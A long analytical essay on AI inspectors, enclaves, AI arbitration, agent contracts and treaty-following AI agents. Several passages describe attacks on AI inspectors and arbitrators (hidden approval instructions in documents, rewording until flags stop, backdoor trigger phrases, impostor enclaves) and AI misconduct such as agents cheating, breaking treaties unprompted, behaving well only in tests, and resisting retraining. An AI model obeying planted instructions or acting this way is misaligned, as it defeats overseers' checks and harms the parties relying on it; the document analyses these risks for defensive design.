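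Enclaves add little overhead, less than 7 percent in benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026). But A has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature only identifies the program. To find out whether the program will judge well, A has to examine the model and the code, so Shumailov and colleagues expect full checking to be practical only when both are public.

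Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. In secure multi-party computation, the parties' computers exchange encrypted data to work out an answer together, without any party learning more about another's data than the answer reveals. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without saying how much they own. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about its data, such as that a total is below a limit, without revealing the data. The security of these methods depends mainly on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard to solve, and some multi-party methods also assume that the participants don't conspire.

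Running a language model under cryptography is slow. Duddu and He cite a multi-party system that needed about five minutes per token (a word or part of one) to run a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 500-token report would take about 42 hours. Cryptography is much more practical for small, exact calculations. Shumailov and colleagues suggest combining it with a model that would handle the documents nobody can reduce to a formula. In their test, an early Gemini model was poor at checking solutions to a colouring puzzle but more often wrote correct code for checking them. An inspector could similarly use an ordinary program to count chips and the model to read the correspondence about them.

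None of these methods can verify that the data A supplies are true or complete. They also protect whoever uses them, so an enclave could hide a cartel's audit of its members' sales as well as a state's military records.

### Laboratory tests

Duddu and He present their system as the first working version of the environment that Shumailov and colleagues proposed. They ran three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in an enclave on commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware. In one task, the system had to answer questions about a document supplied by another party without revealing any details listed as sensitive, such as names and places. They trained the models to resist attempts to extract these details, and had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite any that revealed them.

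Under attack, the unprotected models reproduced sensitive details word for word in 57 to 100 percent of their answers. The training reduced this to between 11 and 18 percent, and the checker reduced it further to about 1 percent. When the questions asked for secrets indirectly, for example by asking the model to describe them or spell them out, the protected system still revealed something in 2 to 5 percent of answers. The protection lowered the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

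A leak in 3 percent of answers may be tolerable for a business, but that rate is high for military secrets. If leaks were independent, 50 questions would have a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of exposing something. The true rate of indirect leaks may be higher, because Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to catch them and to count those that got through, so a leak the model failed to recognise would be neither blocked nor counted. An inspector that can answer only YES or NO can leak far less, which is a strong argument for restricting the output instead of removing secrets from it afterwards.

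Inventors face a commercial form of the same trade-off. An investor won't pay for an idea unseen, and an inventor who reveals it may get nothing. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting two AI agents negotiate inside an enclave, where the inventor's agent can safely reveal the whole invention. If the agents agree on a price, the enclave releases the invention and the payment; otherwise, it deletes the invention and the conversation. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. In the paper's model, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor receives 70. Without the enclave, the inventor would reveal nothing and keep the 40.

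Stephenson and colleagues, some of whom work for an investment firm and a blockchain company, offer an economic model and not a deployed system. They do calculate how valuable a secret the arrangement can protect. The parties divide the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k providers would have to conspire to read it. Each breach has a probability p of discovery, and a provider that is caught pays a penalty C. The conspirators all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and share the secret's value equally. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as that value is no more than

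k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 20 percent chance of discovery and a penalty of $10 million, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth $2.5 million, and three providers together can hold one worth $28.6 million. The calculation is less reassuring for governments, because a state's nuclear plans have no obvious price and a provider that broke an enclave on its own government's orders might face no penalty.

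An AI agent that handles secrets also has to judge whether it is dealing with a real enclave. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much they disclosed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the instructions described an unprotected setting and 0.45 when they only claimed that the agent was in an enclave. It was 0.47 when a check confirmed the claim and 0.09 when the check failed. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but three also disclosed less after a successful check than when given the claim alone. Bottazzi and Park simulated the enclave and the checks, so the study shows only how models respond to messages about security. Even so, an impostor could apparently obtain secrets from some agents just by claiming to be secure. The party under inspection would do better to have an ordinary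 program verify the enclave's signature, and to give its agent access only if the signature is valid.

### Checking a limit on AI development

An agreement to limit AI development is hard for any inspector to check. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what it is computing, and the records that would show this include valuable commercial and military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examined whether states could verify such agreements. It made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover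 that work too.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
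| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings are Harack and colleagues' judgements, based on existing research and discussions across several disciplines. The most striking rating is the one for data centres, which changes from "no" to "yes". That change depends on a layered scheme, which would work roughly as follows if two states agreed to cap the computing used to train any one model.

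Each state declares its data centres and AI chips, and the other uses satellites, power consumption data and intelligence to look for undeclared ones. Equipment in the declared centres then produces a cryptographic commitment for all the code and data involved. A commitment is a short string that does not reveal the data but lets anyone who later receives the data confirm that they are unchanged. The inspected state then sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two states built and guard together. The neutral centre compares the data with the commitments, runs the agreed checks along with tests that the inspecting state keeps secret, and releases only the result.

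The neutral centre could do much of its checking on a random sample of records. If 1 percent of the records came from a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. The inspected state could not alter the sampled records beforehand because they would no longer match the commitments. Ordinary software could add up the computing used, but an AI inspector would be more useful where applying the rules requires judgement, such as deciding whether a job labelled as weather forecasting was really training a language model.

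Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing the commitments. One uses suitable enclave features that some leading AI chips already have. The other uses new devices in the network equipment to record everything that passes through. The report estimates that states might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas any new mechanism on the AI chips themselves would take several years to spread. States could also make the network devices together in older factories, since the devices don't need the most advanced production methods. But the report leaves open what the network approach would cost at full scale. It also suggests human sources, such as access to staff, as a further check that states could set up quickly but shouldn't rely on alone.

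Existing enclave features had serious gaps when Shumailov and colleagues reviewed them in early 2025. They wrote that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips lacked the memory protection found in ordinary processors and had no way to ensure that nothing remained after use, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on. The 2026 laboratory work shows that small models can run in such enclaves at a reasonable cost. The five-year estimate is for a full verification scheme between rivals who want to cheat, which the laboratory work does not test.

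Existing inspectorates use machine learning for more modest tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has worked on software that helps its staff search surveillance footage and satellite images. The software can save inspectors a lot of time, but it doesn't ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because it assists people who already have access to the images.

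### How an inspected party could cheat

The simplest way to defeat an AI inspector is to keep evidence from it. A company can keep a second set of accounts, and a state can train its model in an undeclared data centre. The inspector may notice discrepancies, such as electricity bills too large for the declared machines, but careful cheats will remove those too. Honest parties also suffer, because it is hard to prove that something does not exist. An AI inspector could have read every file in Iraq without recruiting informers or planning a coup, which might have eased Saddam Hussein's fears, but it couldn't have ruled out a laboratory that appeared in none of the files. Physical searches and intelligence would still be necessary, and they bring back some of the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

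Attacking the hardware is harder but potentially more rewarding. A machine's owner can measure its calculation times, power use or electromagnetic signals, and sometimes work out a secret key from them. If the owner obtained an enclave's signing key, they could forge the proof that the agreed program is running. Duddu and He excluded such attacks from their study. Rival states also have reason to distrust each other's chip makers, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They therefore want continuous physical monitoring of the machines, and suggest running the two methods of producing commitments side by side so that one compromised component does not defeat the whole scheme.

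The inspected party can also attack the model through the documents it hands over. It might hide an instruction to approve everything in a long technical appendix, or keep rewording its records until the model stops flagging them. Fully checking an enclave requires the model to be public, which lets a cheat practise on its own copy for months before the inspection. For a similar reason, Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep some of their tests secret. But a secret test could be used for spying, so the inspected state needs some proof that the test does only what the other side claims.

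False alarms could ruin an agreement between honest parties. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring never accuses an innocent state, but a machine that reads everything will sometimes do so. If it checks 10,000 records a month and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises ten false alarms. In the earlier worked example, a 1 percent monthly chance that an error would end the deal removed about 12 percent of the deal's value. If any false alarm would end the deal, the inspector could wrongly flag only about one record in a million to keep the risk that low. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before a penalty. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of calling in people only when the automated system gives an ambiguous signal. But those people would see the secrets, so a system that often relied on them would offer little more privacy than an ordinary inspection.

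Adding a second AI inspector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two inspectors that each miss 10 percent of violations will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent. If both run the same model, a document that fools one will probably fool the other, and the pair may still miss close to 10 percent. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses if the companies trained them on similar data. The two states could each choose an inspector, but each would then have to make sure that the other's inspector wasn't built to leak secrets.

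An inspector might also favour the party it inspects, as human auditors can when they depend on fees from the companies they audit. Under an agreement on AI development, the companies able to build the best AI inspector may be the ones it has to inspect. A company could train the model to approve any file that contains a certain phrase, and this would be hard to find even if the weights were published. Even without sabotage, AI agents may approve one another's work without verifying it. The parties can test for such bias by planting violations among the records. If the inspector catches all of 300 planted cases, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of cases like those. The test works only if the inspector can't distinguish the planted cases from real ones and the inspected party doesn't know which ones were planted.

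## Can AI judge and enforce ordinary contracts?

Most contracts involve less sensitive information than the secrets of a missile base. For example, a customer might say that her new shelves are crooked, while the carpenter blames the wall. A court can decide who is right, and so can an arbitrator, a private judge whom both parties agree to obey. But going to either one often costs more than the sum in dispute, and both sides know this when they sign.

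Suppose the carpenter can build the shelves for $1,500 and charges $2,000, payable on completion. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new customer will find an excuse not to pay. If recovering the money would cost more than $2,000, he will write it off, so the average job earns him

0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,500 = −$100.

He turns the work down, although most of his customers would have paid. Asking for the money in advance would only pass the risk to the customer. If an arbitration service charges $100 and decides correctly 90 percent of the time, the carpenter can expect to recover 0.9 × 2,000 − 100 = $1,700 when a customer refuses to pay, which leaves him $200 after his costs. The average job then earns 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 200 = $410, so he accepts the work.

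Cheap rulings also have to discourage dishonest refusals. A customer who refuses to pay without good reason wins one case in ten, so refusing costs her $1,800 on average, while paying costs $2,000. The contract therefore needs a penalty for losing, and a penalty of about $222 would make refusing cost as much as paying (0.9 × $2,222 ≈ $2,000). If the arbitrator were right only 60 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be about $1,333, and a customer whose shelves were crooked might be afraid to complain.

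### The AI arbitrator at the American Arbitration Association

The American Arbitration Association launched what it calls an AI Arbitrator in November 2025. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 annotated arbitrators' decisions from construction disputes. The system takes two-party construction cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure.

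1. The claimant pays $2,500 and describes the dispute. The other party has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it declines, a case that the contract already sends to the association follows the ordinary procedure.
2. The parties take turns to file arguments and evidence, with 10 business days for each submission.
3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct its summaries.
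4. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has selected from the association's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

Under the rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The association says on its website that only the human decides the case. How much the human decides in practice will depend on how closely he or she checks the draft, and checking takes the time the system is supposed to save.

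Citing early results, the American Arbitration Association claims on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, that the system reduces cost by 35 to 45 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent. It gave Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* a more optimistic estimate, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45. Parties who used every day the rules allow would wait more than nine weeks. These figures don't measure whether the awards are right. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

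ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian arbitration company, launched a fixed-fee service in August for disputes too small to justify the usual cost. Its AI makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then checks that the reasoning is sound. The company says this takes less than two months. The fee is $2,500, which would make the service useless to the carpenter.

### Escrow and smart contracts

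If the carpenter wins an award and the customer still refuses to pay, the carpenter has to ask a court to enforce the award, which brings back some of the cost he was trying to avoid. Escrow solves this problem. The customer deposits the $2,000 with a third party before work begins, and the third party releases it when the job is finished or when an arbitrator decides who should have it. Locking up $2,000 for two months costs the customer about $33 at an interest rate of 10 percent.

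A fully automated service could combine escrow with an AI arbitrator that decides cases alone. A standard contract clause would send any dispute to the arbitrator. Each party would submit evidence through a private channel, and the arbitrator would request anything that appeared to be missing, such as courier records or photographs. It would then release the deposit, divide it or impose a penalty. The loser could appeal to a human, and auditors would re-examine a random sample of rulings. If most people accepted the rulings, the cost of resolving a dispute could fall towards the cost of running the software.

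A smart contract could hold the deposit. Köksal (2025), in *How America’s AI Action Plan Could Shape AI Arbitration*, describes an arbitration award that directly triggers a smart contract to pay the winner. This removes the third party who might steal the money and prevents the loser from delaying payment.

But a smart contract can directly check only what its own blockchain records, such as balances, dates and digital signatures. An outside source, which programmers call an oracle, has to report whether the shelves are finished. A courier's scan could serve as an oracle, but it proves only that a parcel arrived, not what was in it. Neither party's word is reliable, because a dishonest customer will deny that she is satisfied and the carpenter will say the work is done whether or not it is. An AI arbitrator could act as the oracle and weigh both accounts, but the payment would then be only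 as reliable as the arbitrator's ruling.

Software can establish what the parties agreed to more easily than it can judge the quality of the work. The National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. The protocol creates a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms and attaches it to the payment, so neither side can later pass off a different version as the original. This record would settle a dispute over whether the price included delivery, but not one over whether the work was good enough.

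### How well do language models judge?

Polish judges assessed several models on the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that the models recalled the law far better than they applied it. GPT-4.1, released in early 2025, reached 88.4 percent accuracy when it could look up legal sources, and extracted formal details such as dates and parties with more than 97 percent accuracy. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72 percent, while accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40 percent. The judges found "cardinal errors" in the written work.

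Newer models would probably do better, and the association's system has had special training. But the pattern in the older models' results still matters for choosing which cases to give an AI. Many disputes over small sums depend on a date or an unpaid invoice, and even the older models handled such questions well. They did worst at the kind of reasoning needed to decide whether a builder took reasonable care.

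*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models as judges for bias linked to characteristics of the people in a case and of the procedure. Its main tests set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. Average inconsistency was still over 15 percent, and 14 of the 15 models showed significant unfairness. Human judges are inconsistent too, so these figures cannot show whether replacing them with models would make matters worse. Finding out would require giving human arbitrators and models the same case files and comparing how consistently each group decides them.

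One model's bias can also do more damage than one person's. An arbitrator who dislikes a certain kind of contractor affects only the few dozen cases he hears, while a model that handles most of an industry's disputes would repeat its bias in all of them. The random audits would have to be large to find it. An auditor who re-examined 100 rulings and found 10 wrong could say only that the true error rate is probably between about 4 and 16 percent.

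A party could also try to manipulate the model, for instance by hiding instructions in an exhibit. Arbitration has some protection against this because the opponent also reads the exhibits and has reason to object. Skilful argument is harder to guard against. The association sells a Resolution Simulator, which produces a non-binding ruling from one party's submission alone, and Quinn Emanuel say it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A well-funded party could keep rewriting its case until the simulator ruled in its favour, then file that version. The opponent's reply may undo the advantage, but an opponent who cannot afford the same practice starts at a disadvantage.

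Quinn Emanuel also report doubts that a machine can judge whether a witness is telling the truth. The system avoids this problem for now because it is restricted to documents, but the association plans to extend it to other types of case.

### Contracts with gaps

Even an arbitrator who never made a mistake could not enforce a term that nobody wrote, or one whose breach nobody can prove. The theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed, starts from these limits. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every situation or describe each one precisely enough to write a clause for it. Sometimes both know what happened but have no evidence that would convince an outsider.

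*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which selfish parties will produce a good result. The paper is about situations that call for different conduct but that a contract has to treat alike.

Suppose a builder is laying the foundation for a customer's house. On firm ground a shallow foundation is enough, but on soft ground the house will crack unless the foundation is deep. The two kinds of ground are equally likely, and only the builder can tell which one is there. Digging deep costs the builder 20 more, and cracks would cost the customer 80. The table gives the joint value of the job to the builder and customer.

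| Foundation | Firm ground | Soft ground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shallow | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Always deep | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| As the ground requires | 100 | 80 | 90 |

If a contract cannot refer to the ground, it can still require a deep foundation every time, which yields an average of 80, or 10 less than the ideal. The customer might do better by paying exactly 20 extra for a deep foundation, because the builder would then gain nothing by digging too deep or too shallow and might simply do what the ground required. But if concrete soon covers the foundation and nobody can measure its depth, payment cannot depend on depth. A selfish builder then always digs shallow, and the average falls to 60.

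Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the best achievable joint value and the best that self-interested parties will reach under a given contract. They prove that the gap is positive for every available contract, assuming each leaves some chance of a situation in which at least one party would gain by departing from the best conduct for the group. The result follows because the parties fall short of the ideal in those situations and cannot exceed it in any other.

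The result therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when a contract can cover everything, or when the parties can make unlimited payments conditional on the right outcome. In the example, an enormous penalty for cracks might persuade the builder to dig deep on soft ground, but few builders would sign such a contract if a dry summer could also crack the walls. Huang and colleagues consider complete contracts unrealistic, which seems right for most work that requires care or judgement. Better monitoring can still reduce the loss. With a camera in the trench and an AI inspector that could recognise soft ground, the contract could set the depth according to the ground.

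Their own remedy is to change the agents' goals so that each maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total, where λ measures how much the agent cares about the group. On soft ground, digging deep costs the builder 20 and raises the group's total by 60, so a builder with λ of at least one third will dig deep without any clause or penalty.

### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues then tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 27,000 single-round games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, but a contract could depend only on whether the agents cooperated. Some agents had no contract, some negotiated an unenforced contract in ordinary language, and others negotiated a contract that a coding model turned into a program, which then enforced it. The table gives the average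 efficiency, where 100 is the best joint result.

| Contract | Agents told to maximise their own payoff | Agents with neither instruction | Agents told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Written, not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Across the models, enforcement produced cooperation in 82 percent of these games, but efficiency stayed near 40 among the selfish agents because they put in less effort. When the researchers removed the hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 points to 16, a gap that could have been due to chance. A second game, in which cooperation pays only if the partner cooperates too, showed a similar pattern. These results fit the theory well.

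The middle column gives less support to the paper's conclusion that agents must be built to care about the group. Models with neither instruction scored almost 90 with a written contract, and enforcing it did not raise their score. However, a company may well tell its agent to maximise profit, which would put the agent in the first column. And the agents in Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues' catering contracts often cheated despite a written agreement.

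Huang and colleagues made agents group-minded by adding a line to their instructions, but they warn that a single selfish agent can exploit the rest and make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before dealing, but this again raises the problem of determining a model's intentions. A company may also object to a purchasing agent that gives weight to the supplier's profits. If the agents of two rival sellers gave weight to each other's profits, they would have one more reason to keep prices high.

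### The case for leniency

Suppose a storm delays the shelves by a day and the contract calls for a $500 deduction for lateness. Many customers would pay the full price anyway, especially if they hoped to hire the carpenter again. A smart contract would deduct the money at once. Exact enforcement can therefore prevent people from overlooking a breach when insisting on the terms would do more harm than good.

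Huang and colleagues found a related problem when they ran 900 simulations of agents sharing a fishing pond. Agents with enforced contracts wrote limits so cautious that they caught less than they safely could, and the enforcement worked as designed and held them to those limits. They renegotiated in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient. When the fish multiplied at a known rate, enforced contracts significantly reduced the agents' total gain compared with having no contract, while unenforced written contracts increased it.

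Leniency also has drawbacks. A carpenter who knows that customers always forgive a day's delay has less reason to be punctual, and a large customer can press for leniency that a small one would not get. The contract can keep most of the benefit of leniency by starting enforcement only when the injured party complains, as the law usually does, and by letting the two sides agree to release the deposit. The American Arbitration Association lets parties pause a case for 30 days to seek a settlement.

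An AI arbitrator may be more flexible than a smart contract, because it can apply a phrase such as "reasonable delay" that no programmer could turn into a formula. Another option is to make the ordinary-language text binding and treat the code as an attempt to carry it out. If the two differ, a court or arbitrator follows the text. Huang and colleagues based their enforced contracts on this idea. They did not measure how faithfully their models turned clauses into code, though the models seemed good at it.

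### Who answers for a wrong ruling?

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association wrote in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the final award. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline, as Mondaq summarises it, likewise states that using an AI tool does not reduce the tribunal's responsibility for the result. The arbitrator takes responsibility for the award by signing it, but under the association's rules neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for damages, so a party that loses because of a mistake receives no compensation.

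That party also has few chances to correct the mistake. The parties see the summaries of their submissions but not the AI's analysis of the key issues or the draft award. After the arbitrator signs, the parties have 10 business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator can fix only spelling, typing or arithmetic errors. Courts in the United States overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, and a misreading of the contract is seldom enough. Showing both parties the draft before the arbitrator signs it would let them catch more errors, but it would also add another round of argument.

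A further question is whether a human who merely signs the machine's work is still acting as the arbitrator. Bloomberg Government describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has handed over his role. Köksal argues that a human should validate every award, partly because the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce one another's arbitration awards, requires an authenticated original. If a smart contract pays an award automatically, the winner may never need a court to enforce it, so the award may escape this check. The escrow could at least hold the money until the time for an appeal has passed.

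If no human signs the ruling, the contract would have to say who bears the loss when it is wrong, and the obvious candidate is the company that runs the service. Suppose the company charges $100 to decide a $2,000 dispute and promises to repay the full $2,000 to anyone who wrongly loses. Its fees would cover the repayments only if at most 5 percent of its rulings were wrong, and the limit would be lower once it also paid for its computers and for the people who decide which rulings were wrong.

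## Could AI systems make treaties between states hold?

A court can seize the assets of a company that ignores an arbitration award, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members can veto such a measure against itself. Strong states that sign a treaty therefore have to enforce it against each other. A state that discovers a breach can stop complying too, impose sanctions, or leave the treaty.

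In the earlier worked example, both sides stopped complying after a breach, and the deal held as long as each would discover cheating within nine months. If sanctions added 5 a month to the cheat's losses for as long as the breakdown lasted, the deal would hold even if cheating took up to 15 months to discover. But sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and a large economy can often find other customers. If sanctions added only 1 a month to the cheat's losses, the limit would rise only from nine months to ten.

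Treaties often let states leave legally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A right to leave makes states more willing to sign, but a treaty with that right does little to reassure Fearon's declining state, because its rival can wait until it is stronger and then give notice.

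### Agents that break the law for their state

Until recently, a state could break a treaty only through people acting for it. An officer may refuse an unlawful order, tell a journalist about it, or worry about a trial under the next government. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could carry out states' treaty obligations, argues that an AI agent loyal only to its state would have little reason to hold back in these ways. It might also be better than a person at hiding what it had done. In experiments the article cites, people who delegated a task to a machine often got it to cheat without asking outright, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

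Such an agent might break a treaty without being told to. Suppose A and B agree to share the profits from their AI industries, and A tells an agent to make A as rich as possible. The agent could set up companies abroad that pay A's citizens directly, so that the money never reaches the shared fund. A's government may know nothing about it, but B can't tell whether the agent acted on its own or on secret orders, and may well assume it was ordered to. If B foresees this, it may refuse to sign even when A's leaders are sincere.

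In the worked example, an unordered breach, like a false alarm, ends a deal that both governments wanted to keep. If lawless agents have a 5 percent chance of ending the deal this way each month, its value falls from 142.9 to 114.3. The risk of ending the deal then deters a month of deliberate cheating only if it is at least 17.5 percent, up from 7.5 percent. Undisciplined soldiers have always caused states some trouble of this kind, and *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that reputation and the fear of retaliation would still hold many treaties together. How much worse AI agents would make the problem depends on how often they break rules unprompted, which nobody has measured for agents working for governments.

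### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

The proposed remedy builds on law-following AI, O'Keefe and others' idea of agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent obeys its state except where an order would breach a designated treaty. The parties choose the text, and each ensures that its agents consult it before accepting a goal or taking a step towards one. The text limits what the agents will do even if they neither respect the treaty nor fear punishment, much as AI companies already train models to follow a written set of principles.

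An agent can read a very long document quickly, so the treaty could be far more detailed than one written for diplomats. It could set separate rules for each military base or undersea cable, and others that apply only if a certain technology appears. But negotiators would still have to agree on all of it, and a longer text may contain more contradictions for a lawyer to exploit.

Suppose states A and B each agree to deploy no more than 200 medium-range missiles, and A has 195 at its bases. A general tells the AI agent that runs A's military transport to move 12 more to a northern base by Friday and record them as training rounds. Under the procedure that *Treaty-Following AI* outlines, the agent would handle the order as follows.

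1. It notices a possible breach, since 195 + 12 = 207, seven more than the limit.
2. It finds the relevant terms. The treaty exempts training rounds but defines them as missiles without warheads, and the stock records show that these 12 have warheads.
3. If the text leaves any doubt, it consults earlier rulings by the treaty's tribunal and other sources that the treaty allows.
4. It estimates the probability that the move would be a breach, here almost 100 percent, and compares it with the risk that the treaty tolerates, say 5 percent.
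5. It refuses, and suggests moving only five missiles or first withdrawing seven from other bases.

The general could still try to get around the refusal. He could order human crews to drive the missiles north, but they might talk. He could alter the stock records so that the agent mistook the missiles for training rounds. He could divide the job among several agents, with one moving the missiles, another moving the warheads and a third putting them together. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent might judge its own part lawful. Or he could borrow an agent from a ministry that the treaty doesn't cover. Extending the treaty to every agent in the country would prevent that, but it would give B a reason to inspect far more of A's affairs.

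Even rare mistakes would add up. If A's agents applied the treaty 100,000 times a year and erred once in every 10,000, they would make ten mistakes a year. Some of these would be refusals of lawful orders, which could be dangerous in a crisis. For example, if B had already broken the limit, A might be entitled to suspend the treaty, and A's agents would need to know who can declare the suspension and on what evidence.

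### Who decides what the treaty means?

Suppose the treaty doesn't define "deployed", and A keeps ten missiles on trains that travel between its bases. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) has default rules for interpreting the word. The interpreter reads the treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other international law that binds them. If the meaning is still obscure or the result is absurd, it can turn to the records of the negotiations. The ordinary meaning of "deployed" may not settle whether the ten missiles count. But if the treaty's purpose is to prevent surprise attacks, missiles that can be launched from a train should probably count.

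Language models can already produce respectable arguments of this kind. In 2025, AI-written submissions entered anonymously in a leading student competition in international law received average to superior scores. But when the law scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested models on unwritten international law, the models described the correct method and then failed to follow it, relying on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence of what governments had said and done. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might not mind how an agent reasons, as long as tests show it reaches answers all the parties accept. Newer models probably argue better, but an agent loyal to its state could use that skill to find more convincing excuses for it.

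Under the default rules, agents also consult outside evidence, which a state could falsify. The article cites 2025 studies of a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Leading chatbots then repeated false stories at least a third of the time. A could similarly publish masses of false reports online that every government treats missiles on trains as exempt. Restricting the agents to an authenticated archive would make this much harder.

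The parties can also agree on their own definitions and set up a special tribunal to interpret the treaty. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, including the missiles on trains, so that both sides' agents work from the same answer. Without a common ruling, each side's agents may choose the defensible reading that suits their state. A's agents would leave out the ten missiles and B's would count them, so A would believe it had complied while B saw a breach. A tribunal prevents this only while both states accept its authority, and they could leave the treaty if its rulings drift too far from what they intended.

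If A's agent breaches the treaty despite its training, B will want to hold A responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which international courts widely treat as authoritative, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for the acts of others who follow its instructions or are under its control. The commission's commentary assumes that a human being has some part in every act of a state, so it is uncertain how the articles apply to a highly autonomous agent.

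*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state controls an agent closely enough to be responsible for what it does if the state gives it instructions, supplies its computing power and can switch it off. The agent would not have to become a legal person, and making it one under international law might help the state deny responsibility for it. A treaty clause making each party responsible for its agents would remove most of the doubt. It would also stop an agent from reasoning that the treaty binds only states and so does not apply to it.

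### Checking a rival's agents

B also has to know that A uses the agents it promised. An AI inspector could check whether the models in A's declared data centres have the same weights as the approved model, and a secure enclave could prove which program is running. *Treaty-Following AI* also suggests connecting every agent to a certified server, which could compare a random sample of the agent's legal judgements with those of an independent AI. These checks would not reveal an agent in a hidden data centre, or one that a private company runs on A's behalf. Matching weights also wouldn't guarantee that an agent follows the treaty, since a model may behave well only in tests.

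Treaty-following AI agents would add most where forbidden conduct is hard to observe, such as breaking into a power grid or using AI to speed up secret research. If state B can count state A's missiles, it has less need to check the agents that move them. B would also soon notice a missed payment under a profit-sharing treaty, but it might never trace a cyberattack to A. For conduct that is hard to observe, B would have to rely almost entirely on tests of A's agents, and if the test results were wrong, B would have little chance of finding out from the agents' later conduct.

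A could also pass every inspection and then retrain its agents. Retraining may take only days, whereas building missiles takes years. Regular checks would show that the weights had changed, but A also has legitimate reasons to update its models. The treaty could require both sides to approve each new version, but B could then use its veto to keep A's armed forces on outdated models.

The agents might refuse to help with any retraining that removed their commitment to the treaty. This would make A's promise much stronger, but a system that resists its government's changes could be very hard to correct if a mistake in training had given it the wrong goals. *Treaty-Following AI* raises a similar problem with agents that make sure their successors follow the treaty. Such agents might need more access and authority than states would grant, and a faulty agent could misuse both.

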